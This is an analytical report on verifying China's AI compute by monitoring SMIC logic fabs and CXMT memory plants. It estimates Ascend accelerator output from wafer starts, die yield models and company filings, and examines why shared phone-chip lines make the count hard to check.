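# Monitoring chip fabs and memory production to verify China's AI compute

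## Why count AI chips at the factory

Monitoring chip production is a proposed way to find out how much AI computing power ("compute") a country has. An outside party watches the plants that make AI chips and works out how many they could have produced. Intelligence agencies could do this on their own, or inspectors could do it under an agreement. China is the most important case. US export controls bar Chinese firms from buying the best foreign AI chips, so a growing share of China's compute comes from its own plants. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (August 2026) forecasts that domestic products will make up nearly 90 percent of the country's high-end AI chip market in 2026.

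AI chips are worth counting at the factory, as well as at the data centre, largely because a factory is much harder to hide than a chip. A modern fabrication plant, or fab, takes about three years and ten billion dollars to build, according to *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023). A chip is about the size of a postage stamp, and chips in use are hard to find unless their owner gathers them in one place. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with 10,000 top-end chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, report that developers are learning to spread one training run over several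 sites, so many small data centres can act as one. A hundred thousand chips spread over a thousand sites may therefore escape notice, even though the same few fabs made them all.

### How an accelerator is made

The unit to count is the accelerator, an AI chip that combines one or more logic dies (the pieces of silicon that compute) and memory in one package. Huawei's Ascend series is the leading Chinese line. Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu also design accelerators.

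Production starts with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon, usually 300 millimetres across. Each blank wafer that enters the line counts as one wafer start, and fabs state their capacity in wafer starts per month. In a step called lithography, the fab coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and shines ultraviolet light on it through a photomask, a kind of stencil that carries the circuit pattern. The fab then develops the coating, which opens gaps in it, and etches away the material under the gaps. It washes off the coating and begins again with the next layer. Over hundreds of steps, the fab builds the transistors and then the metal wiring between them.

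Chinese fabs cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines needed to print the finest patterns, which only the Dutch firm ASML makes. They use the previous generation, deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, and expose the same layer several times, which is slower and costs more. SMIC, China's leading foundry (a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs), makes logic dies for Huawei this way on its 7nm-class processes, N+2 and N+3. "7nm" names a technology generation and no longer corresponds to any dimension on the chip. Huali, part of the state-owned Hua Hong group in Shanghai, is a second, smaller candidate for making advanced logic. Several newer fabs in Shenzhen have ties to Huawei, and outsiders know much less about them.

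A finished wafer carries a grid of identical dies. A saw cuts them apart, and testing shows which ones work. The share that work is the yield. A single flaw can ruin a die, and a large die is more likely to have one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, thinks this is probably why Huawei moved to smaller dies. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the Ascend 950 of 2026 has two of about 400.

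Memory comes from other plants. Ordinary DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, delivers data too slowly for most AI work, so memory makers stack DRAM dies and wire them together vertically through the silicon. The product is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is counted in stacks. CXMT, in Hefei, is China's largest DRAM maker and its main domestic source of HBM. XMC, in Wuhan, is a much smaller source, making a tenth as much HBM as CXMT in Epoch's model.

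Advanced packaging joins the logic dies to the HBM stacks. A packaging line mounts them side by side on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring that carries thousands of connections between them. Liao argues in *Inside China's Advanced Packaging Rush* that this step increasingly determines how many AI chips reach customers. JCET and Tongfu are the established Chinese contractors. Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* describes it as unclear whether SMIC could package the 910C itself or had to use a firm like JCET, a detail outside observers need and often lack. The finished accelerator passes a last test and goes into a server, which typically holds four to eight of them.

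One chip can do several times the work of another, so measuring compute requires converting accelerator counts to a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, which is a chip's peak arithmetic rate divided by that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI uses the rate for eight-bit numbers, at which the H100 reaches 1,979 trillion operations per second. The Ascend 950 reaches about 1,000 trillion, so it counts as about half an H100. The 910C does not natively support eight-bit arithmetic, so Epoch compares it with the H100 on sixteen-bit numbers.

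Analysts have published several estimates for 2026. Epoch's median is 1.07 million Ascend 950s and 430,000 of the older 910Cs, which together equal about 880,000 H100s. The 950s account for about 540,000 of these H100-equivalents, or roughly 0.5 per chip, and the 910Cs for the other 340,000, or roughly 0.79 per chip. Because the older chip counts for more than the newer one, counting units alone would be misleading. H100-equivalents also ignore memory, networking and software, and Epoch thinks the measure overstates how well Huawei's chips perform in practice.

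### What has been proposed

The proposals come mostly from work on how states could verify a treaty about AI. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten methods, including fab inspections. Inspectors would establish how many chips a plant makes and of what kind. They could use the plant's floor area or its number of lithography machines to estimate its maximum output. They could also take sample chips partway through production and check them against any design rules in the agreement. Wasil and colleagues list hidden manufacturing capacity as the way a state could evade these inspections.

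Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of each part of production monitoring. They rated inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs "high", using human inspectors, cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits, and they think it could be ready in under a year. They also rated intelligence gathering on unregistered plants "high". They rated tracking raw materials and components "medium", with an estimate of one to three years, and are unsure whether the materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. These are rough judgements by two researchers, not results of trials. Scher and Thiergart also assume political will comparable to the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, but worldwide, and they leave the practical details of tracking chip production to others.

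The most formal text is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States. Its Article VI would place AI chips under monitoring from fabrication until they are in a declared facility. This covers the production of both HBM and logic, then testing, packaging and assembly. Including memory improves on proposals that mention only the logic fab, because inspectors can compare memory production with logic production as an independent check. But the draft leaves the hardest questions, what counts as a chip production facility and how to monitor one, to an annex.

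### The comparison with fissile material

Scher and Thiergart want states to treat AI chips with a seriousness similar to that which they give nuclear materials. The comparison is with fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium without which nobody can build a nuclear weapon. As an argument it has four premises:

1. The input is scarce.
2. It is necessary.
3. Few plants make it.
4. Outsiders can observe those plants.

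If all four conditions hold, anyone monitoring the plants can work out the most a country could have, as Western intelligence tried to do with Soviet fissile material during the Cold War.

The argument for counting AI chips at the factory was based on a supply chain concentrated in a few companies and plants. According to notes to a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese foundry TSMC fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced logic. Probably only two or three plants run the process used for most AI chips. ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, and two or three companies dominate HBM. The notes conclude that such a chain would be "relatively easy to monitor and hard to clandestinely replicate". Scher and Thiergart similarly wrote that fewer than 20 facilities in the world made cutting-edge AI chips, and that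 tracking parts such as EUV machines would probably prevent covert production for years, provided no alternative way of making chips became viable.

China has a route to making AI chips without TSMC or EUV. Part of this route was visible before the proposals appeared, since SMIC's N+2 process had reached volume production in 2023.

Of the reasons to count chips at the factory, scarcity has held up best. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) puts China's logic process three to five years behind TSMC and CXMT three to four years behind the leading memory makers. Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million accelerators in 2026 have Chinese-made HBM. But this scarcity comes from export controls and immature factories, and the Chinese government is spending heavily to end it. Epoch uses projections in which CXMT's HBM capacity grows from 5,000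 wafer starts per month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028.

The premise that the input is necessary holds for compute in general. Grunewald and Phenicie point out that consumer graphics cards could in principle train an AI system, but that in practice every frontier developer used AI chips, and OpenAI used about 25,000 of them for GPT-4. The premise has failed twice for the particular components that the proposals picked as checkpoints.

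Looking for EUV machines is the first check that fails, because an inspector who finds none at SMIC learns very little about what chips it can make. The journal American Affairs describes SMIC as under pressure to make Huawei's most advanced designs by getting as much as it can out of its existing foreign equipment. Wasil and colleagues suggested that an inspector can easily tell what kind of chips a plant can make if it does have EUV machines.

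The notes on If Anyone Builds It propose recognising AI chips partly by their large capacity of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). But Epoch AI believes that the Ascend 950PR, one of two versions of Huawei's 950 chip, has no HBM and uses something closer to LPDDR, the cheaper and slower memory found in phones. Epoch relies on indirect evidence. The chip's memory bandwidth is half that of the 910C, and in a purported photograph the memory modules sit too far from the logic dies to be HBM. If Epoch is right, the 950PR makes up 750,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million accelerators for 2026, and an inspector who counted only HBM stacks would miss half of them. The slower memory does limit the chip, making it suitable mainly for the first stage of answering a query, when the system reads the user's text. Nuclear inspectors don't face the same problem, because every nuclear weapon needs fissile material.

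Only a few plants make AI chips and their memory, and this is still true in China. Sinocities' *China's chip cities* describes how these plants cluster because city governments provide the land and much of the finance. Epoch AI expects more memory makers, including JHICC and Swaysure, to have meaningful HBM capacity by 2030, but the list would still be manageable. The larger problem is that even perfect monitoring of China's fabs would miss the foreign-made parts in Chinese accelerators. According to Epoch AI, a teardown of Huawei's 910C found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had obtained roughly $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through an intermediary, and Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before US controls on them took effect.

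The remaining option is observation. The plants are in plain view, and CXMT's complex near Hefei airport appears on public maps. Scher and Thiergart consider satellites ready to use for spotting fab construction. Satellite images are less useful for determining what a plant produces. A roof looks the same whether the line below it makes phone chips or accelerators, and a photograph can't show whether the yield is 30 percent or 60, though the higher yield doubles the output. Chips that have left the plant emit no radiation for a detector to pick up.

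### Estimating without consent and verifying with it

The four premises serve two different activities. In the first, a government estimates another country's production without its consent. It relies on what arms-control treaties call national technical means, such as satellites and intercepted communications. Wasil and colleagues also include customs data, financial records, energy monitoring and whistleblowers under this heading. They name local chip manufacture as the way to evade customs data, and China now does this on a large scale, although its fabs still import machines and parts. The resulting estimate is a range whose width depends on quantities the plant's owner keeps secret, such as yield.

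If a country declares its production and lets inspectors check, they can test the declared figure against production logs, stock counts and serial numbers. This is much easier than estimating production from outside, but only covers the plants the country declares. The verifier must still estimate the output of any other plants from outside, and in the scenario Scher and Thiergart plan for, the state may spend billions of dollars on deception.

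How precise a production estimate must be depends on its use. A warning of rapid growth needs the least precision, because it compares two figures from the same method, and errors common to both cancel. If an analyst puts SMIC's yield 30 percent too high in both years, both totals are wrong but the ratio between them is still right. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend units in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026, growth of nearly 90 percent. The same percentage error in both years, even a large one, would not change that growth rate. An unnoticed change in yield between the two years would distort it, and yields on a young process do change.

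A production cap is more demanding. Suppose that the errors of an estimate are proportional to output and roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, with standard deviation σ. A verifier who accepts one false alarm in twenty must set the alarm 1.65σ above the cap. To catch a violator nineteen times in twenty, the violator's true output must lie another 1.65σ above the alarm. Reliable detection therefore begins only when output exceeds the cap by a factor of

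e^(3.3σ)

With σ at 0.3, an error of about 30 percent, the factor is 2.7, so the violator can more than double the permitted output and still have a fair chance of going undetected. An error of 10 percent lowers the factor to 1.4. Catching a 10 percent excess requires an error of about 3 percent, which seems very hard to achieve without access to the plant's records.

Declarations of stocks are even harder to verify, because the absolute amount matters. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger from existing chips comes from the number outside monitoring, whatever share of the total it is. If a country has two million H100-equivalents, a 5 percent error in the count could leave 100,000 unaccounted for. The draft treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, and Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to complete a run of that size. If 100,000 worked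 together as efficiently, they would take less than three hours.

Errors in a stock also accumulate, since the stock is the sum of all past production and imports, minus exports and scrap. The draft therefore calls for each party to provide a register of its chip clusters, rather than deriving stocks from production. The register would include serial numbers where they exist and be updated at least every 90 days, and parties would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. The production count can then be used to check the register, because the country has to account for any chip that left the packaging line but appears in no declared facility.

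## Estimating logic die output from wafer starts and yield

To estimate how many working logic dies a fab makes in a month, an analyst multiplies three numbers:

good dies = wafer starts × gross dies per wafer × die yield

Gross dies per wafer is the number of complete dies that fit on a wafer, working or not. Anyone who knows the die size can calculate it closely. Nearly all the uncertainty about China's logic output comes from wafer starts and yield, which are commercial secrets.

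### From a wafer to working dies

Dividing the area of the wafer by the area of a die gives too high a count, because dies are rectangular and the wafer is round. A common approximation subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge:

N = πd² / 4A − πd / √(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and A is the die's area. For a 300 mm wafer and the Ascend 950's 400 mm² logic die, the first term is 177 and the second is 33, which leaves 143 dies. The formula ignores the saw lanes between dies and the unusable few millimetres at the wafer's edge. Leaving out a 3 mm rim lowers the count to about 137, a small correction compared with the errors in yield.

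The simplest yield model supposes that fatal flaws land on the wafer at random and independently of one another. If there are D flaws per square centimetre on average, a die of area A has AD flaws on average, and the Poisson distribution gives the chance that it has none:

yield = e^(−AD)

In this formula, A is in square centimetres. Doubling a die's area squares its yield, so if half the dies of one size work, only a quarter of dies twice that size will.

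Neither SMIC nor Huawei publishes a defect density, so analysts infer it from the estimated yield of a particular chip. Epoch AI assumes a 70 percent yield for the Kirin 9020, a 137 mm² phone processor that SMIC makes for Huawei. Solving e^(−1.37D) = 0.70 gives a defect density, D, of about 0.26 per square centimetre. At that density, a 400 mm² die yields about 35 percent, or some 50 good dies out of 143 per wafer. Each Ascend 950 needs two such dies, so one wafer supplies the logic for about 25 accelerators, before any losses in packaging.

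The 70 percent figure is an assumption, which Epoch uses to show why large dies are hard to stack. Applying it to the Ascend 950 adds another uncertainty, because SMIC makes the Kirin 9020 on its N+2 process and the Ascend 950 on the newer N+3, and new processes usually start with more defects. The table shows how the estimates change if the true defect density is lower or higher than 0.26. Its last column covers the 665 mm² die used in the older Ascend 910C. About 80 of these dies fit on a wafer.

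| Defects per cm² | Yield of 137 mm² phone die | Good 400 mm² dies per wafer | Good 665 mm² dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 81% | 78 | 30 |
| 0.26 | 70% | 50 | 14 |
| 0.40 | 58% | 29 | 6 |

An analyst who knew only that the phone chip's yield was between 58 and 81 percent would therefore be unsure of Ascend 950 output by a factor of 2.7, and of 910C output by a factor of more than five. In general, an error of 0.1 in the defect density changes estimated output by a factor of e^(0.1A), or 15 percent for the phone chip, 49 percent for the 950's die and 94 percent for the 910C's. An error in wafer starts changes the estimate by the same percentage whatever the size of the die.

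The same arithmetic shows what Huawei gained by moving to smaller dies. At 0.26 defects per square centimeter, a wafer of Ascend 910C dies supplies about seven accelerators, equivalent to 5.6 H100s. A wafer of Ascend 950 dies supplies 25, equivalent to nearly 13 H100s. A design change can therefore double the compute per wafer without changing what an outside observer sees at the fab.

Engineers use other yield models when flaws cluster, as they often do in practice. If the same number of flaws falls in clumps, more of them land on dies that were already ruined, and more dies escape. Murphy's model allows for this by letting the defect density vary across and between wafers:

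yield = [(1 − e^(−AD)) / AD]²

The negative binomial model has a separate parameter for clustering, α:

yield = (1 + AD/α)^(−α)

In the negative binomial model, a small α means that defects cluster strongly, and the results approach Poisson as α grows. The choice of model matters most for large dies. If an analyst fits each model to the same 70 percent phone yield, Poisson gives 50 good Ascend 950 dies per wafer, Murphy gives 54, and the negative binomial with α = 2 gives 58. For the 910C's die, Poisson gives 14 and the negative binomial gives 21. Poisson is a reasonable first estimate for the 950, but may be too low for the 910C.

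All of these models can underestimate the number of usable dies, because a designer can include spare cores and switch off faulty ones so that a flawed die can still be sold. Nvidia's H100, for example, ships with 132 of its 144 processor blocks enabled. Fabs also scrap some wafers during production, so wafer starts exceed finished wafers, which lowers the number of dies per wafer started.

### What outsiders can learn about each input

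Die size is the easiest input to establish. A laboratory buys the product, opens the package and measures the die under a microscope. The spacing of the transistors and wires identifies the process, and often the foundry. This is possible even when the manufacturer has announced nothing. TechInsights' *SMIC's Next Generation Process* examined SMIC's 7nm technology in a Bitcoin-mining chip. But one chip shows only that the process worked at least once, not how many other chips failed or how many wafers the fab ran.

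Counting lithography machines gives an upper limit on wafer starts. Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that a scanner prints 200 wafers an hour and runs 80 percent of the time. It would then complete about 117,000 wafer passes a month. If each 7nm-class wafer needs 35 passes, one scanner can support about 3,300 wafer starts a month, and a fab with 45,000 monthly starts needs 13 or 14 scanners. With 50 passes per wafer, the limit would be 30 percent lower.

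Even an exact count of machines leaves open what they are making. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a report by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, point out that ASML's NXT:1980 scanner can make 7nm-class logic and that China may import it, even for certain SMIC plants. The same machine also makes much older kinds of chip. Nor does every machine that SMIC owns add to its capacity. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* quotes SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, telling investors that the company had bought some key equipment before it could get the supporting tools. Some of it might therefore not form production lines that year. (What tool imports and servicing reveal is a separate subject.)

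Satellite images also show the size of a fab's building. An analyst can roughly estimate the fab's maximum capacity by comparing its floor area with that of a fab whose output is known. The two fabs have to use similar processes, because a 7nm-class wafer made without EUV goes through many more steps than a 28nm wafer, so the same cleanroom (the dust-free hall where the machines stand) handles fewer of them. Even a finished building may be partly empty while its owner waits for tools.

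Electricity use helps to tell an empty building from a working fab, since consumption rises as the machines start up. It is a weaker guide to monthly output, because fabs run around the clock and use much of their power to filter and cool the cleanroom air, however many wafers they process. If several processes share a site, the total also doesn't show how much each one uses.

None of these methods measures yield, so outsiders depend on people who have seen data from the fab or its customers, and their public statements are vague. Patel and colleagues call SMIC's 7nm-class yields "poor" and attribute this to an immature process, export controls and the difficulty of making large dies. In Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, a source says the main bottleneck was still the "quality and quantity of the output". Both descriptions are consistent with every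 row of the table above.

### What SMIC publishes

SMIC is listed in Hong Kong and Shanghai and reports results every quarter. For the third quarter of 2026 it reported capacity of 1,116,800 wafers a month and utilization of 97.3 percent, up from 93.7 percent in the second quarter, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). These figures help estimate SMIC's wafer starts but don't settle the number.

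However, the figure covers everything SMIC makes, in 8-inch equivalents. SMIC's *Announcement of 2026 Interim Results* (2026) says the company counts each 12-inch (300 mm) wafer as 2.25 wafers, the ratio of the two areas. If SMIC made only 12-inch wafers, its capacity would be about 496,000 a month. But it also runs 8-inch lines, and a Chinese-language newspaper report, 世界新聞網's *中芯Q3報喜 獲利4.2億美元年增1.2倍*, puts the 12-inch share of wafer revenue at 78.9 percent. Since 12-inch wafers probably earn at least as much for their area as 8-inch ones, SMIC's 12-inch capacity is probably no more than about 390,000 wafers a month. An advanced line of 20,000 wafers a month would be only 4 percent of the company's total capacity, and one of 45,000 would be 9 percent, so the total can't show which figure is right.

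The utilization rate has similar limits. It is the number of wafers produced divided by estimated capacity, so a wafer on which every die fails counts as much as a perfect one. It is also an average across the company's lines. If advanced lines make up 9 percent of capacity and run at 70 percent while every other line is full, the company would still report 97.3 percent.

SMIC used to break down its wafer revenue by process generation, although it combined 14nm and 28nm in one line. Its recent results break revenue down by region, application and wafer size instead. Its 2026 interim report lists no research projects finer than 28nm, and an executive told Nikkei Asia that SMIC does not explicitly call any of its facilities "advanced". Even when the company discusses AI, it talks about products other than advanced logic chips. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution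 accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that Zhao attributed the unexpectedly strong third quarter to AI-related demand for power-management, specialty memory and controller chips.

SMIC's revenue offers a partial check on estimates of its advanced wafer output. The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m* reports that wafers brought in 95.9 percent of the company's $3.19 billion in third-quarter revenue, which puts 12-inch revenue at about $2.4 billion. If SMIC charged $10,000 for an advanced wafer, a price chosen purely for illustration, selling 45,000 a month would bring in $1.35 billion a quarter, more than half of its 12-inch revenue, while selling 20,000 would bring in 25 percent. SMIC doesn't publish its prices, but an analyst who learned them from a customer could use this calculation to rule out some of the higher estimates.

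The filings are more useful for measuring growth. SMIC ended 2025 with capacity of 1.059 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month, according to TrendForce, so it added about 58,000 in the first nine months of 2026, equal to at most 26,000 12-inch wafers a month. AnySilicon reports that SMIC added capacity for about 8,000 12-inch wafers a month in the second quarter, which accounts for nearly all of that quarter's growth. SMIC's advanced capacity can't have grown by more than 26,000 wafers a month unless the company converted older lines or leaves some advanced lines out of its published total, and an outside observer can't exclude either possibility.

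### The dispute over advanced capacity

Two estimates of China's advanced capacity at the start of 2026 differ by more than a factor of two. In February 2026, Nikkei Asia cited two unnamed people who put China's output of "relatively advanced chips" at less than 20,000 wafers. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC alone would have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month at 7nm and below by the end of 2025, a figure they called conservative.

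Nikkei Asia doesn't say whether its figure is per month, but it must be, because an annual figure would be too low to supply Huawei's phones. Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year. At Epoch's assumed yield, a wafer carries about 320 good phone processors, so every ten million phones would need about 31,000 wafers. Tom's Hardware also reads the figure as monthly.

Differences in coverage make the conflict worse, because Nikkei Asia's figure should be the higher of the two. It covers all of China, while the SemiAnalysis figure covers only SMIC. Nikkei Asia also describes 10nm chips as advanced, a slightly wider definition than "7nm and below".

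A more promising explanation is that Nikkei Asia's sources described output, whereas Patel and colleagues estimated capacity. This would explain the whole gap only if SMIC's advanced lines had been running at less than 44 percent of capacity. SMIC's overall utilization was 95.8 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Even if all of the idle capacity had been in the advanced lines, 45,000 wafers of capacity would still have produced about 25,000, so idle lines could explain most of the gap but not all of it. That much idle advanced capacity also seems unlikely at a time when Chinese chip designers were competing for advanced wafers.

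The 45,000 figure may also include machines that were not yet in working lines. Tom's Hardware, which gives SemiAnalysis's estimate as roughly 50,000, links it to SMIC's continued purchases of foreign equipment. If the estimate is based on purchases, the incomplete lines Zhao described would make it too high. Nikkei Asia's sources may have counted only what the fabs produced. Different definitions therefore probably explain part of the gap, but the sources also disagree about how much of SMIC's equipment was in use.

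Neither number is reliable enough to use alone. Nikkei Asia's comes from two people whose positions are unknown. Patel and colleagues publish more of their reasoning, but their claim that at most 20,000 wafers a month would produce "millions of Ascend die per month" can't be right as written. That many wafers would produce only about 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size, even if every one worked. At 0.26 defects per square centimetre, 20,000 wafers a month would give about 3.4 million good dies a year, so Patel and colleagues may have meant "per year".

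An estimate from the bank UBS, quoted by Tom's Hardware, can't be used to choose between them. UBS gave a combined "capacity expansion" at advanced fabs of 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025 and 50,000 to 60,000 or more in 2026. Tom's Hardware treats the 2025 figure as China's existing capacity and says it covers processes from 28nm and 22nm downwards. But UBS's wording suggests capacity added during the year. That reading also fits better with the 150,000 to 160,000 wafers a month that UBS heard China was aiming for by the end of 2027, since capacity would otherwise have to almost triple in one year. On either reading, a figure that includes 28nm can't be compared with one for 7nm.

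For late 2026 there are forecasts and reported plans, but no comparable count. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The 2026 increase of 15,000 is within the limit of 26,000 implied by SMIC's filings. Nikkei Asia's sources said that China aimed for 100,000 wafers within one to two years, an increase of more than 80,000, which is harder to reconcile with the filings. Zhao expected SMIC to add about 40,000 12-inch equivalents in 2026 across all its processes. To reach China's target by itself, SMIC would have to devote two full years of such growth to advanced chips or convert older lines. According to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, Hua Hong was expected to contribute only several thousand 7nm wafers a month by the end of 2026. The output of the newer Huawei-linked fabs is unknown.

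### How wide the estimate is

If wafer starts at the beginning of 2026 were between 20,000 and 45,000 a month and the defect density was between 0.15 and 0.40, the formula gives 7 million to 42 million good Ascend 950 dies a year, assuming the lines made nothing else. That would be enough logic for 3.5 million to 21 million accelerators. If each of the two input ranges has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value, and their errors are independent, the combined error has a standard deviation of about 0.39 on the logarithmic scale. By the rule for production caps given earlier, a verifier relying on this estimate could reliably detect a violation only once output was about 3.6 times the permitted amount.

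The low end is more than three times Epoch's estimate of 1.07 million Ascend 950s for 2026. At the middle defect density, making 1.07 million would take about 3,500 wafers a month, or 18 percent of the lower capacity figure and 8 percent of the higher. SMIC could therefore double its production of Ascend dies without adding capacity, by moving wafers from phone chips to accelerators.

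## Separating accelerators from phone chips on shared production lines

SMIC makes accelerators on the same 7nm-class lines as phone processors and several other kinds of chip. Even an exact count of the wafers those lines processed would not show how many accelerators they made, because the photomasks determine which chip is made. Each design has its own set of masks, and SMIC's 7nm process has more than 60 lithography layers, according to *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023). The fab can change products without new machines by loading a different set of masks and adjusting some machine settings.

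Several things slow the switch without preventing it. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor for *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* and noted that two designs on the same process can have very different upper wiring layers. A new mix of products can therefore overload some machines and leave others idle. N+3 also has finer wiring than N+2 and needs more masks, so a wafer moved to the newer process takes up more machine time. Wafers already on the line still come out as the old product, weeks or months later.

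### Who competes for the wafers

Huawei's design arm, HiSilicon, designs Kirin phone processors, Ascend accelerators, Kunpeng server processors and networking chips. The Kirin 9030 and the Ascend 950 compete directly for capacity on SMIC's N+3 process. On N+2, Huawei's older chips compete for capacity with those of Cambricon, which aims to deliver 500,000 accelerators in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes that capacity as a more immediate constraint than design skill. Most of these chipmakers have no alternative to SMIC. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* calls SMIC the sole domestic source of silicon for Ascend and Cambricon accelerators, though SMIC is now licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong at the government's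 direction, according to Ahmad and Wagner.

Last year's split of SMIC's capacity between accelerators and phone chips is a weak guide to next year's. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues thought that Ascend received a fairly small share because phone chips, being smaller, made better business sense, but they added that this "can change quickly". Profit may also matter less in future. VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc sẽ tăng gấp 5 lần sản lượng chip tiên tiến*, relaying Nikkei Asia, reports that the state will coordinate how China's planned extra output is allocated, with Huawei first, followed by Cambricon, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and Moore Threads.

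One published breakdown of N+2 capacity is inconsistent. TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%* puts Huawei at 15,000 wafers a month, or 43 percent of capacity, and Cambricon at 3,000 to 4,000, or 9 to 11 percent. It also puts the line's total capacity at 70,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, but 15,000 is only 21 percent of that. The percentages for both companies would fit a line of about 35,000 wafers a month. Even a correct share for Huawei would not be enough to determine Ascend output, because it doesn't show how Huawei divides its wafers between phones and accelerators.

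The Cambricon figure is at least plausible. Bloomberg reported a yield of about 20 percent on the company's largest dies, according to Tom's Hardware. At 0.26 defects per square centimetre, the middle value used earlier, that yield corresponds to a die of about 620 mm². Each wafer would then carry 17 good dies. If each of the 500,000 accelerators used one such die, Cambricon would need about 2,400 wafers a month.

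### What 1,000 wafers are worth

Suppose SMIC moves 1,000 wafers a month from a 137 mm² phone chip to the 400 mm² die of the Ascend 950. At 0.26 defects per square centimetre, a wafer supplies 321 working phone chips or the logic for 25 accelerators. Each month, Huawei loses about 320,000 phone chips and gains the logic for 25,000 accelerators. Over a year, it gains the logic for 300,000 accelerators, which is equivalent to about 150,000 H100s in compute.

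This takes 5 percent of a line that starts 20,000 wafers a month, or 2 percent of one that starts 45,000. Both shares are far smaller than the uncertainty about the line's capacity, so an outside estimate of total wafers would not reveal the change.

Huawei gives up about 13 phone chips for every accelerator it makes. The number depends on yield, and is about 10 at 0.15 defects per square centimetre and about 18 at 0.40. A fab with fewer defects therefore gives up fewer phone chips when it switches to accelerators, and making phone chips helps a fab reduce its defects. When the first N+2 phone chip appeared in 2023, Patel and colleagues predicted that SMIC would probably be able to make large AI dies within two years. A treaty that limited accelerators but not phone chips would let fabs keep reducing their defects by making phone chips.

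Sources disagree on whether N+3 can switch from phone chips to accelerators. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) judged the process unsuitable for data-centre AI chips because large dies would yield too poorly. But Epoch AI reports that one version of the Ascend 950, with its dies made on N+3, was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026. These accounts are easier to reconcile if the objection applies mainly to very large dies. TechInsights' own *The $100 Billion Question* suggested that smaller dies joined by advanced packaging could give Chinese designers reasonable yields.

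China could shift much more than 1,000 wafers. Patel and colleagues see no strategic reason for Huawei to make phone chips, since Oppo and Xiaomi can still have theirs made at TSMC, so Chinese consumers would not run short of phones. If Huawei makes 40 million phone chips a year, a round number for illustration, they take up about 10,400 wafers a month. Using all of those wafers for the Ascend 950 would supply logic for another 3.1 million accelerators a year, twice Epoch's estimate of Huawei's entire output in 2026. Huawei would still need memory and packaging for them.

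### Subtracting the phones

Phones are easier to count than accelerators, because shops sell them and market researchers track shipments. This suggests a way of estimating accelerator output by subtraction:

accelerator wafers = total advanced wafers − phone wafers − wafers for other chips

To count the wafers used for phone chips, an analyst starts with shipments of each Huawei model, then uses teardowns to identify each model's chip and process. For example, TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) found that this phone uses only the Kirin 9030 Pro, made on N+3. Ahmad and Wagner put the Kirin 9030's area at about 140 mm², nearly the same as its predecessor's. Dividing the number of phones by good dies per wafer gives the number of wafers used.

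The table applies this method to 40 million phones a year. It assumes that every remaining wafer carries Ascend 950 dies, so it gives an upper limit for each case.

| Defects per cm² | Phone wafers per month | Accelerators per year, 20,000-wafer line | Accelerators per year, 45,000-wafer line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 8,900 | 5.2 million | 17 million |
| 0.26 | 10,400 | 2.9 million | 10.5 million |
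| 0.40 | 12,600 | 1.3 million | 5.6 million |

Subtracting the phone wafers lowers every estimate but raises the ratio of the highest to the lowest from six to 13. One reason is that poor yield increases the number of wafers the phones use and reduces the number of accelerators each remaining wafer produces. The other is that removing a similar number of wafers from both lines takes a much larger share of the smaller one. Even if an analyst knew both the 20,000 total and the 10,400 phone wafers to within 10 percent, with independent errors, the remainder would be uncertain by about 23 percent.

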